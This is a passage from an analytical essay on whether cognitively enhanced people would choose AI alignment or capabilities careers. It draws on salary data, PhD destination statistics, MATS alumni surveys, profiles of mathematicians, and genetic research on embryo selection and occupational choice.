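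Hardly anyone gets an offer like this. A copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) on the website Fast AI Jobs gives a median of $300,000 and a maximum of $500,000 for 89 research-engineer salaries listed on the site. Even these research engineers are unusually well paid. In *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026*, Ngo (2026) reported a projected average of $121,667 for new computer science PhDs in the United States, down 4.2% from 2025, after a 9.2% fall the previous year.

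The Meta offer is worth about 514 times that average per year. Adding one person on $62.5 million to 1,000 people on $121,667 would raise the average to about $184,000 without raising anyone else's pay. An enhanced graduate would probably earn more than the typical PhD, but famous packages don't show what most people in a large cohort could expect to earn. If thousands of people could do the work for which Meta offered $250 million, no company would need to pay so much for one of them.

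### Where new AI PhDs go

Many new AI PhDs stay at universities despite the difference in pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics on AI, covers people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada.

| Destination | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |
| Total in these sectors | 362 | 442 |

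Industry's share of these jobs fell from 77% to 65%. If the 2024 total also includes people who were unemployed, self-employed or in other work, the shares were 63% for industry, 32% for academia and 2% for government. Universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates, although Stanford HAI attributes all the growth to universities in its summary.

The shift may not last. According to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, industry's share of new computing PhDs from American universities fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, but rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% between 2024 and 2025. These figures include subjects such as databases and computer graphics. Across the American departments that responded in 2025, 935 of 2,093 new PhDs were known to be in industry and 578 had no recorded destination, so industry's true share could be anywhere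 from 45% to 72%.

Some graduates who chose universities probably gave up a lot of money for freedom or a chance to teach, but others may have had no offer from a company. Comparing several offers made to the same person, as Stern did, would separate the two groups, but nobody has published such a comparison for AI PhDs. Knowing whether a graduate went to a university or a company also doesn't tell us whether they work on alignment or capabilities, since people work on both in each.

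The United States and Canada produced only about 459 new AI PhDs in 2024. If an enhanced cohort of 1,000 people all completed AI doctorates in the same year, they would more than triple the annual supply. Companies and universities would have to create many more research posts, or some of these graduates would not find one.

### Money and openings for alignment

According to Schneier on Security, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and are expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. Most of the increase is for physical infrastructure such as data centres.

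Dedicated alignment funds are tiny by comparison. Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project that July with £15 million (about $20 million). The two total about $60 million. The four companies expect to spend roughly 11,000 times as much in 2026, and Jane Street paid its staff more than 150 times as much in 2025.

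The comparison with the four companies exaggerates the imbalance in research. A data centre used to serve customers costs a lot but may do little to advance capabilities. AI companies also pay for alignment research. If half of the roughly 600 technical safety workers counted in 2025 were at companies and each cost $500,000 in salary and shares, the companies would spend $150 million a year on them, more than twice the size of the two funds. Much of the money for alignment may therefore depend on how well those companies sell capable models.

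Shifting the balance of researchers toward alignment would cost much less than matching the companies' spending. Hiring 60 more people at $500,000 each would increase an alignment field of 600 by 10% and cost $30 million a year. Increasing a capabilities workforce of 10,000 by the same proportion would cost $500 million a year. One rich donor could afford the $30 million but would have to pay it every year, and the new researchers would also need computing power and supervisors.

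Job advertisements are a poor way to count openings. The Fast AI Jobs page listed about 400 open roles at Anthropic in mid-2026, including jobs outside research. One advertisement can lead to several hires or to none. Applicants for Anthropic's alignment science post must say which teams interest them, and the company drops the application if none of those teams is hiring.

The field's growth rate is a better guide to how many newcomers it can take. If a field of 600 technical safety workers grew by 26% in a year, its rate between 2022 and 2025, it would add about 156 posts worldwide, besides the vacancies left by people who quit. Even if all those 156 posts went to members of an enhanced cohort of 1,000, fewer than one in six of the cohort would get one.

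### When willing people cannot find a post

A person who wants to work on alignment but can't find a job may end up in capabilities, because the two fields need similar skills. Someone who can train language models and run experiments on them could apply to both the alignment and training teams at OpenAI. If only the training team had a vacancy, the applicant might take it and hope to move later. Ellul and colleagues found that people tend to stay in the industry where they start. Changing teams within a company should be easier than changing industries, but a promotion or valuable shares could keep someone on the training team.

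In the illustrative cohort of 1,000, suppose 200 people prefer capabilities and 100 prefer alignment, and both fields keep their earlier sizes. If alignment has 20 vacancies and everyone else who wanted one goes into capabilities, alignment grows by 10% and capabilities, with 280 recruits, by 2.8%. If alignment has only four vacancies, it grows by 2% and capabilities by almost 3%, so capabilities grows at a faster rate even though one enhanced person preferred alignment for every two who preferred capabilities.

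Experience requirements can have the same effect. Anthropic does not require a doctorate for alignment science, but it looks for significant engineering experience and some AI research experience. Google DeepMind asks for at least three years in software or machine learning. New graduates may have to get that experience in capabilities work first. Paid training posts in alignment would give them another option.

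A shortage of posts also discourages some people from applying at all. A student might be willing to earn less in alignment but not to spend two years preparing for a job that only one applicant in ten will get. Enhanced people would be stronger applicants, so this might deter them less. A few could start their own groups if a funder could recognise a good proposal from someone without a reputation. But most 22-year-olds need a salary, and many would want colleagues who could teach them.

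Location limits the choice further. The jobs at AI companies are mainly in or near San Francisco, with some in London or New York. Anthropic sponsors visas but warns that it cannot obtain one for every candidate. Olympiad medallists often emigrate, so distance alone would not exclude everyone, but a willing researcher in a country with no alignment group might have to move abroad or work on something else.

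### How far ahead these figures apply

Current salaries are almost useless for predicting what an enhanced adult would earn in the 2050s. Jane Street's pay pool more than doubled in one year, while projected starting pay for computer science PhDs fell for two years running. The four technology companies' spending is expected to grow by 71% between 2025 and 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $139 trillion in 2036, more than the world economy now produces in a year, so the growth will have to slow long before any child conceived now leaves school.

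The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that 15% fewer students started computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024. Fewer graduates could push salaries up in a few years, unless AI does more of their work. By the 2050s, AI might have replaced most human researchers, or made the few people who could judge the AI's results extremely valuable.

Typical salaries for alignment and capabilities researchers should stay fairly close as long as the same people can do both jobs. If a company paid its alignment researchers half as much as equally able capabilities researchers, many of them could ask to change teams or apply to a competitor. That pressure would weaken if alignment became a separate profession, perhaps one based on philosophy or mathematics that capabilities teams didn't use.

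The pay gap at the top could also last, because companies make money directly from better capabilities. Governments could narrow it by requiring companies to provide strong evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, since alignment researchers who produced that evidence would then bring in revenue.

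## What able people do once they know the case for alignment work

Most people in the career studies chose their work without hearing any argument about AI risk. An enhanced cohort would probably hear such arguments from childhood, so the closest available comparison is with able people who already know them. The main flaw in this comparison is that most of those people sought out the subject themselves and probably cared about it before anyone trained or recruited them.

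Suppose 10,000 able students hear the case for alignment. A hundred find it convincing enough to apply for training, and 78 of those later work in the field. A survey of the trainees would find 78% working in alignment, although only 0.8% of the students who heard the case chose it.

### Alumni of alignment training

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors for a research project. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* gives the results of a 2024 survey of people who took part in the program's first four rounds, from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of those alumni, 72 (46%) responded. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

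| Current work | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Job or internship in alignment or control | 35 | 49% |
| Independent alignment research | 21 | 29% |
| Job or internship in AI capabilities | 1 | 1.4% |
| Other | 15 | 21% |

*Control* here means limiting the harm a misaligned AI could do. "Independent" research could be anything from a funded project to a gap between jobs. One alumnus had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

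Another two people who said they worked on capabilities answered too late to be counted in the statistics. Including them would raise the share to about 4%. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third worked with start-ups meant to improve AI safety, work that many people would not call capabilities research.

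About 85 alumni did not answer. Even if all of them had gone into capabilities, 56 people would be in alignment and 86 in capabilities, a ratio of about two to three. That is far better than the illustrative break-even ratio of one to 50, and better than the one to three in the most pessimistic estimate. So on almost any assumption, people who finish this kind of training help alignment more than capabilities, at least if they are equally productive in both.

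It is much less clear that the training caused their choices. MATS paid $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, but 30% of the alumni said they would have taken part without pay, so many were probably committed before they arrived. The programme may have had more effect on their output, since 78% said their publications possibly or probably would not have appeared without MATS. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would test both effects better.

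The survey is also weak evidence about exceptional ability. A fifth of the respondents had a PhD, but degrees cannot show which of them, if any, were profoundly gifted, or whether the most able were more likely than the others to stay in alignment.

### Programmes for gifted teenagers

SPARC in the United States and ESPR in Europe are summer programmes for mathematically gifted teenagers. They teach subjects such as probability and decision-making, and some pupils first come across arguments about AI risk there. An enhanced cohort might be more like these pupils than like MATS alumni, because the pupils are younger, schools and contests have already selected many of them for mathematical talent, and few have chosen a career.

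Counting how many pupils later work on alignment would not show what effect the programmes had. As an invented example, suppose 10 of 200 pupils go into alignment, compared with two of 200 applicants who just missed a place. The programme would then account for about eight of the ten. But if 40 of the pupils and 30 of the other applicants went into capabilities research, it would also have added about ten people there. A real assessment would need all four counts. Eight extra people in alignment for ten in capabilities would be an excellent result for alignment, even though most of the pupils who went into AI would be working on capabilities.

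### Recruiting mathematicians and other academics

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tried to interest newcomers in alignment through *The Alignment Project*, a call for proposals that welcomed researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and winners could also get computing power and advice from an alignment researcher.

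UK AISI's alignment research fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications. Applications outnumbered the roughly 600 technical safety workers counted in 2025, so the money probably attracted many people from outside the field. The fund has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

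But applying for a grant is a much smaller step than changing careers. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won funding to apply their work on rules and incentives to AI, for example by studying what happens when a system deliberately forgets things. They can do this without leaving economics. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test whether a training method that Silverstein helped develop makes the behaviour of trained models easier to predict. They will also test whether a related change speeds up training, which would help capabilities too. This fits Myers's finding that funding mostly attracts people who can stay close to what they already do. The announcement came at the start of the grants, so it describes the researchers' plans rather than their results.

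Other efforts target mathematicians. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs that an AI system will behave safely, and the British research agency ARIA adopted this as one of its original areas of work. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers open problems as a way into the field, along with a list of courses, research institutes and funders. One course is a month of full-time theory for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists.

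Good problems matter because some mathematicians choose their work by taste. In *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, a self-described "hopelessly pure mathematician" asks which parts of the subject have the most attractive mathematics, and says that nothing in AI research may appeal enough. This person had heard of AI safety and was willing to consider it, but lacked a problem they would enjoy, as the theory of work adjustment would predict.

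#### Persuading colleagues one at a time

People can be very worried about AI without being interested in alignment. In *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, an academic mathematician describes explaining Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to colleagues. In 2025, they stared in disbelief. A year later, some still stared but also asked what they should do. Most were worried about their jobs rather than human extinction. Coda Story found similar worries among mathematicians, who feared that AI companies would use their work without credit or restrict access to the best models.

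The mathematician has persuaded about 20 friends, colleagues and students that the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. This is good evidence that exposure to the case can change able people's beliefs, although the persuasion relied on personal trust and sometimes took forceful conversation. It is little evidence about careers, because someone can accept a 5% risk and keep doing mathematics.

Meanwhile, according to the post, leading mathematicians were joining OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes" (x-risk is existential risk, such as extinction). If so, despite their ability, they had not worked out the argument on their own, even when they were about to join an AI company. This is one person's impression of colleagues, who may have thought about the risk without mentioning it.

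The mathematician thinks it would be much easier to talk such people out of joining AI companies than into doing alignment research. In the illustrative example, one recruit to alignment improves the balance about as much as 50 people staying out of capabilities. Dissuading people would therefore have to be at least 50 times as easy as recruiting them to be the better use of time. If the break-even ratio were one to three, it would only have to be three times as easy.

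Benson-Tilsen replied that pointing people at the parts of alignment that matter doesn't seem to work. He suggested several possible reasons, including overconfidence, an unwillingness to leave hard questions open for years, and perhaps just not being intelligent enough. Enhancement would help with the last of these but not necessarily the others. He also invited mathematicians to work on enhancement.

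Xiaoyu He, a mathematician quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), thinks mathematicians have unusual influence over AI, because companies recruit from universities and many AI safety problems are mathematical, but that they habitually tend to cope with heavy subjects by concentrating on enticing little puzzles. Enhanced mathematicians would be able to concentrate even better, which could either reduce this tendency or make it worse.

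### Jacob Tsimerman

Jacob Tsimerman is the most prominent mathematician known to have moved into safety work. He won two gold medals at the IMO, the second with a perfect score, and received a Fields Medal in July 2026 at 38. He announced at a press conference after the ceremony that he was starting a job at OpenAI (Cohen, *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026). According to *AI Skeptics* (2026), a podcast notice by mathbabe, he is on the company's Safety team. He is on leave from the University of Toronto, so he may go back.

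Tsimerman was worried about AI well before the move. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. "The risks are super high, the stakes are super high," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He told the *Toronto Star* that AI safety was the most important question of our time and that the best place for him to work on it was inside an AI company (Rieger, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). He hopes mathematicians can help prove that complex systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways.

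A reporter who interviewed him wrote in Ultracold's *World’s Best Mathematicians Discuss AI With Me* that he had not yet found the same joy in AI research as in mathematics, but felt he had to switch because the risk was so large. The podcast TOE describes him as grieving over the change. His case is some evidence that concern about the risk can outweigh interest in the work, at least for someone who is able to take the chance.

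Tsimerman may also have had other motives. He expects AI to surpass mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and has stopped taking graduate students because the career they are training for may not exist. According to Quanta Magazine, he enjoys mathematics mainly as a race to solve hard problems before anyone else. As a teenager he gave up olympiads after his perfect score because he had nothing left to win, and a Fields Medal leaves a mathematician in much the same position. He might have been ready to leave mathematics regardless of his views on AI risk.

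That would explain why he left mathematics, but not why he chose safety. As a graduate student, he spent two months at Jane Street and worked part time for another investment firm. He found hard problems and clever colleagues there, but preferred the freedom of long research projects. Someone with his record could presumably also have joined a capabilities team.

The other three 2026 Fields medallists answered the same question about their plans. One meant to continue with partial differential equations, another wanted to experiment with AI, and the third had no idea. One in four is a very high share for alignment, but four people are too few to generalise from, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 80%.

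Terence Tao, another Fields medallist who won IMO gold as a child, has thought at length about AI and reached a different conclusion about what to do. He told Ultracold that AI had plunged mathematics into a crisis of practices and values, and he wants mathematicians to organise and defend their profession. Tao and Tsimerman are both clever enough to follow the argument, so a lack of ability does not explain why they differ.

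### People who worried about AI and then built it

Accepting that AI is dangerous has also led some people to build it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped found OpenAI that December. Elon Musk, another co-founder, had warned publicly about AI in 2014 and started a second AI company, xAI, in 2023. Dario Amodei co-wrote the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then led research at OpenAI before leaving with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021.

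OpenAI's founders said the world needed a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Anthropic has argued that the most serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need access to such models to solve them. Someone could sincerely hold either view and understand the danger. Both views are also convenient for people who would enjoy running an AI company, and nobody can tell from a public statement how much that mattered.

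A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that people find it hard to admit a problem is real unless they see something they can do about it. Speeding up AI is much easier than making it safe, so people who feel they must act may end up speeding it up. An enhanced cohort full of confident, energetic people could be especially prone to this.

Founders matter more than a count of careers would suggest, because they bring other people into a field. Suppose there are 1,000 alignment researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers, and 100 able people accept the case for alignment. Twenty of them become alignment researchers, and one founds a company that brings in 500 capabilities researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. Alignment grows by 2% and capabilities by 1%. If a second person founded a company of the same size, capabilities would also grow by 2%. But if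 each company also brought ten new people into alignment, it would add 1% to both fields and leave the balance between them unchanged.

Others with milder worries about AI have also joined such companies. *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* (Linh, 2026) reports that the number theorist took leave from the University of Virginia to join Axiom Math, an AI start-up founded by a former student. Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* reports that his salary is similar to his old one, although he also has shares. Ono said he wanted to help researchers use AI to think more creatively and across more disciplines. His case is weaker evidence than the founders' cases because he may not have feared that AI would kill people. But it shows that a worried mathematician can move to an AI company without a large rise in salary.

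### Ability, exposure and values

If Benson-Tilsen is right that smarter people would see the danger, concern should rise with ability among people who know the case. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments for months, is a rough test of this. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, a gap that the debate hardly narrowed.

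Superforecasters are good at reasoning about evidence, so their low estimates count against the idea that able people will become alarmed once they hear the arguments. But they earned their reputations on questions about the next year or two. Some of the experts had probably chosen their field because they were already worried. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT, and estimates may have changed a lot since.

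Alignment can matter even if the estimated risk is low. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths. A superforecaster who cared mainly about preventing deaths might take up alignment, while an expert who put the risk at 3% might continue to build AI because of the diseases it could cure. The choice depends on their values as well as how well they judge the risk.

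Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts gives more support to the idea that exposure to the arguments changes people's views. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, either because learning about them makes people worried or because worried people read more about them. Either way, many people able to follow the argument had never come across a central part of it.

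Suppose 10% of a cohort seriously consider the case for alignment, 20% of those find it convincing, and 10% of those convinced take up the work. In a cohort of 1,000, that gives two alignment researchers. If 200 others enter capabilities, alignment needs four researchers to break even, twice as many as it gets.

Greater intelligence would mainly affect the second step. If it doubled the share who were convinced, the cohort would produce four alignment researchers and just break even. If it convinced everyone who considered the case, there would be ten. Exposure affects the first step, and teaching the whole cohort about alignment would produce 20 researchers even if its members were no easier to convince. Values affect the third step, which has as much room for improvement. Enhancement could help at all three steps if it made people more curious and more caring, but advocates can't assume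 that higher IQs alone would do that.

The percentages are guesses, and people who sought out the subject are probably easier to convince than a whole class of schoolchildren. Teaching everyone about AI risk would also interest some of them in AI itself. If the lessons doubled the number entering capabilities to 400, alignment would need eight recruits to break even. The lessons would then have to convince at least 8% of the cohort, assuming one in ten of those convinced still took up the work.

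## Whether enhanced people would resemble today's gifted people

The SMPY participants, olympiad medallists and alignment trainees developed their abilities without enhancement. Their career choices can predict those of enhanced people only if the two groups are alike in the other things that affect careers. Enhanced people would need to have similar upbringings, personalities and interests, and to choose from roughly the same jobs. They would also need to be about as rare, since rarity affects what employers pay and whom a clever child grows up with.

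### How childhood affects the choice of field

Some of the best evidence on upbringing concerns American inventors. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors and traced the younger ones to where they grew up. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. In New York City, where the economists also had school test scores, mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children.

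Contact with inventors seems to explain part of the rest. Children who moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors if they moved when they were young. The effect was also specific to the type of technology. Among adults living in Boston, those who had grown up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, which has many medical-device companies, in medical devices. Good schools could explain why a place produces many inventors, but not why those inventors work on the same kinds of things as their neighbours. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up near women who did, but growing up near male inventors made no difference.

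Parents influence the choice too. *Careers and Intergenerational Income Mobility* (Haeck and Laliberté, 2023) compared the occupations of 2.9 million Canadians with those of their parents, using 500 job categories. On average, having a parent in an occupation made a person nine times as likely to enter it. The ratio was about 15 for lawyers and four for financial analysts. Even so, only about 7% of lawyers' children became lawyers. Having a parent in the same occupation raised the chance of entering it by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a parent in a similar occupation.

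Children may resemble their parents because of genes, money or local jobs, so these ratios overstate the effect of the parent's own choice. Altmejd (2024), in *Inheritance of fields of study*, isolated that effect by comparing the children of people who applied to Swedish universities between 1977 and 1992 and fell just above or just below the admission threshold for a course. The two groups of applicants were nearly identical, but only those above the threshold got in. A parent's degree in a field raised the child's chance of graduating in the same field by 4.6 percentage points, or 46%, which implies an increase from about 10% to 14.6%. In an earlier version, Altmejd concluded that parents acted mainly as role models, based partly on the finding that children were more likely to follow the parent of their own sex. In the later version, a parent's enrolment in a STEM subject also raised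 the child's mathematics scores by 0.18 standard deviations, so skills may play a part.

School can change interests as well. *Malleable Minds*, a study of Romanian high schools, also compared pupils on either side of a cut-off. Assignment to a STEM track instead of a humanities one raised the share who wanted a career in technology or engineering by 25 percentage points. It also changed which subjects and tasks the pupils said they liked. These pupils were near the cut-off rather than exceptionally gifted, and a child who already loves mathematics at 12 may be harder to redirect.

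An enhanced cohort could therefore have the same abilities as SMPY's participants and still choose different careers. Suppose that 1% of children without a parent in AI would become AI researchers, and that AI researchers' children are four times as likely to, just as financial analysts' children are four times as likely to become financial analysts. In a cohort of 1,000 enhanced children, about 11 would enter AI research if 20 had a parent in the field, and about 19 would if 300 did.

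More people in AI would not necessarily hurt alignment. Suppose that children who follow their parents into AI do the same kind of research, and that alignment and capabilities researchers are equally likely to use enhancement. In the illustrative example, those children would then split one to 50, which is the break-even ratio. Alignment would gain if its researchers were more likely than capabilities researchers to use enhancement. That is possible, because some of enhancement's most active supporters worry about AI.

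### Who uses embryo selection

Press reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that technology workers are heavily over-represented among early customers of embryo selection, but the reports rely on interviews and impressions, so it is hard to say by how much. UC Davis quotes one of its academics, Emily Klancher Merchant, as saying that "tech elites" in particular are taking up embryo selection and that many of them also want people to have more children. In Fortune's *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (2025), Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who lives in the area, says people there most want to influence their children's intelligence, personality, mathematical ability, and musical and sporting talent.

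The price of embryo screening limits who can use it. According to The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies*, Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of about $20,000 for a cycle of IVF. Screening ten embryos would bring the total to about $45,000, more than half of a typical American household's annual income. Live Science reports that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans, does not cover IVF.

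Many more people might use the technology if it were cheap. In *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked more than 6,000 Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and that screening was free. About 38% said they would be more likely than not to use it to improve a child's chance of attending a highly ranked college. Answers to a hypothetical question can exaggerate demand, and most couples would have to go through IVF solely to have embryos to screen.

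For now, embryo selection probably matters less than the family a child grows up in. Asia Business Daily's *"Genetic Optimization" for Higher IQ Children Gains Traction in Silicon Valley* quotes the geneticist Shai Carmi, who puts the average gain at 3 to 4 IQ points compared with choosing an embryo at random. A child of two software engineers in San Francisco who gains 4 points will have much the same childhood as an unselected sibling. If such children go into AI unusually often, it will be mostly because of their parents' jobs, their schools and their neighbours.

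The Daily Beast's *Silicon Valley Parents Are Spending $50,000 to Screen Embryos for IQ* reports that some technology chief executives among these parents hope their children will be clever enough to regulate AI. Those children might hear about AI's dangers from a parent who is also building it. They could learn to take the risk seriously, or to see running an AI company as the right response to it.

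#### Whether early users would be rule-breakers

Benson-Tilsen worries that the first parents to use enhancement would be impatient with rules, because people who go ahead first may tend to ignore the real reasons for caution. Their children could both inherit and learn some of this attitude. Benson-Tilsen suspects that extremely clever people may also be inclined this way whatever their parents are like, and thinks society would have trouble regulating people so unlike those it is used to. An adult with little respect for rules might keep working on a dangerous project after others had agreed to stop.

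Wide access would weaken this effect. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 couples are habitual rule-breakers. While the technology is controversial, 10% of the rule-breakers and 1% of the other couples use it. That gives ten rule-breaking couples and nine others, so rule-breakers are more than half of the users. If the technology later becomes ordinary, and 80% of rule-breakers and 50% of the other couples use it, rule-breakers are about 15% of users.

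Benson-Tilsen expects access to become widespread because clinics already sell embryo screening to reduce disease, which gives the public a strong interest in fair access. But the first users' children would grow up before the others, and could set the habits of the group the others later joined.

It is also unclear which field rule-breakers would prefer. An alignment researcher may have to turn down a much larger salary, tell admired colleagues that their work is dangerous, or refuse an order from a manager. A conformist who grew up near AI companies might find it easier to join one. Rule-breaking seems more dangerous where a few people can do great harm alone, as in the search for new ideas about how to build a mind.

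### What genes for intelligence also predict

Embryo selection for intelligence could change personality directly if the same genetic variants affect both. Geneticists look for such overlaps with genome-wide association studies, which test millions of variants to see which are more common in people with a trait. Each variant has a tiny effect, so the studies need enormous samples. According to the review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, the first large study of education, in 2013, used about 125,000 people and found three variants that together explained about 0.02% of the differences in education between people. Later studies used up to 3 million people and found thousands of variants.

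A *genetic correlation* measures the extent to which genetic variants that raise one trait also raise another. It is 1 if the genetic influences on the two traits match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if the variants that raise one trait always lower the other in proportion.

Variants linked to education mostly predict the status of a person's job. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* covers 273,157 people in UK Biobank and reports a genetic correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 between occupational status and education. A surgeon and a judge both have high-status jobs, so this correlation can't be used to predict which of the two a child would become. Predictions were less than half as strong within families as across the population, and common variants did not account for 62% of the resemblance in status between parents and children.

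Cheesman, Anapaz and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic associations with educational fields*, studied what people choose to learn rather than how far they go in education. They used records on 463,134 people from Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, and divided qualifications into ten fields, such as engineering, health and the arts. Common genetic variants explained an average of 7% of the variation in whether someone was in a given field, from 3% for health to 14% for natural science and mathematics. Adjusting for years of education lowered the average to 4%.

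Fields differed genetically mainly on two dimensions, technical (such as engineering) versus social (such as teaching and health care), and practical versus abstract. Variants linked to higher IQ tended to be associated with technical and abstract fields. Technical fields had genetic correlations of −0.42 with extraversion and −0.37 with agreeableness (a tendency to be warm, trusting and cooperative).

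This doesn't show that choosing embryos for IQ would make people less kind, because technical interests can share some variants with IQ and quite different ones with low agreeableness. The strongest correlation Cheesman and colleagues found between technical fields and any measure of IQ or memory was 0.37. Even with that figure and the −0.37 correlation between technical fields and agreeableness, the genetic correlation between IQ and agreeableness could be anywhere from −1 to about 0.7.

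Studies that measure both personality and intelligence are more informative. *Personality and Intelligence: A Meta-Analysis* (Anglim et al., 2022) combined results for more than 160,000 people. Intelligence correlated at about 0.2 with openness (an interest in ideas and new experiences) and almost not at all with agreeableness. These are correlations between test scores, but genetic correlations are often similar.

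The side effects of selection would grow with the gain in IQ. If another trait is about as heritable as IQ, its expected shift is the gain in IQ multiplied by the genetic correlation between the two. The table lists these shifts in standard deviations.

| Genetic correlation with IQ | Gain of 7 points | Gain of 30 points | Gain of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
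| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 1 |

Today's embryo selection would therefore hardly change anyone's altruism or interests. A gain of 50 IQ points might, particularly if only very altruistic people choose alignment. Suppose that the most altruistic 2% of people, or 20 in a cohort of 1,000, would accept a large pay cut to work on it. A 50-point gain would reduce that number to eight or nine if altruism had a genetic correlation of −0.1 with IQ, and raise it to about 43 if the correlation were 0.1. Nobody knows the correlation well enough to say which is closer. Agreeableness is also an imperfect stand-in for altruism, because it includes politeness and trust, which may make a researcher less likely to challenge a manager about an unsafe model.

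Interests are more likely to shift, towards ideas and perhaps towards technical work. That would give both alignment and capabilities teams more potential recruits, without favouring either. The shift would also be hard to detect in any one child. In a separate Dutch sample, Cheesman and colleagues' best polygenic score explained only about 0.5% of the variation in whether people had studied the field in question.

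The result also depends on how a company builds its score. Perline Demange and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction* that 57% of the genetic influence on educational attainment comes from factors other than cognitive ability, such as motivation and personality. A score based on years of schooling would select for some of those traits as well as for intelligence. The geneticist Alexander Gusev has warned, according to Asia Business Daily, that selecting for high IQ could unintentionally favour embryos with a higher risk of autism. Cheesman and colleagues found a genetic link between autism and abstract fields, so this might also affect careers.

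Parents would not at first be able to choose to have a kinder child. Benson-Tilsen points out that a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase, and no accepted test of wisdom or altruism is comparable to an IQ test. Researchers would have to invent one, give it to hundreds of thousands of people whose DNA they had, and use the results to build a genetic score. Until then, the altruism of enhanced people would depend mostly on their families and on chance.

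### People who are cleverer and more numerous

The evidence about gifted people applies quite well to small IQ gains. Someone with an IQ of 137 who would have had 130 without enhancement is within the range SMPY has studied, which runs from about 135 (the top 1%) to 156 and somewhat beyond.

Larger gains would take people far beyond any existing group, so studies of today's gifted people can't settle what they would be like. Benson-Tilsen's target IQ of 205 is as far above 156 as 156 is above 107. Someone who had studied only people with IQs of about 107 probably couldn't have predicted that 15% of the profoundly gifted would teach at universities. People at 205 might find present-day mathematics too easy to be interesting, or see at once which arguments about AI were wrong. They might also want the same things as everyone else, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

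Enhanced people might also have a different mix of abilities. SMPY's participants needed only one extreme score to qualify, whereas selection for general intelligence would tend to raise both mathematical and verbal ability. An enhanced cohort would therefore have smaller gaps between the two than SMPY's participants at the same overall level, so ability alone would push fewer of them firmly towards engineering or the humanities.

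The number of enhanced people matters as much as their ability. About 400 Americans of each age are in the top 1 in 10,000 by IQ. If 1% of those born in a year came from average families and gained 30 IQ points, about 1,700 of them would reach that level, making the total for that age group more than five times as large.

Employers pay exceptional researchers so much partly because there are so few. If there were five times as many, top salaries would probably fall. Suppose Anthropic's top advertised salary for pretraining fell from $850,000 to $600,000, while the top salary for alignment science stayed at $500,000. The alignment salary would then be 17% lower than the pretraining salary, instead of 41% lower. But companies could expand to use the new talent, as the information technology industry did in Sweden, which might keep salaries from falling. Greater supply might also lower pay in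 alignment.

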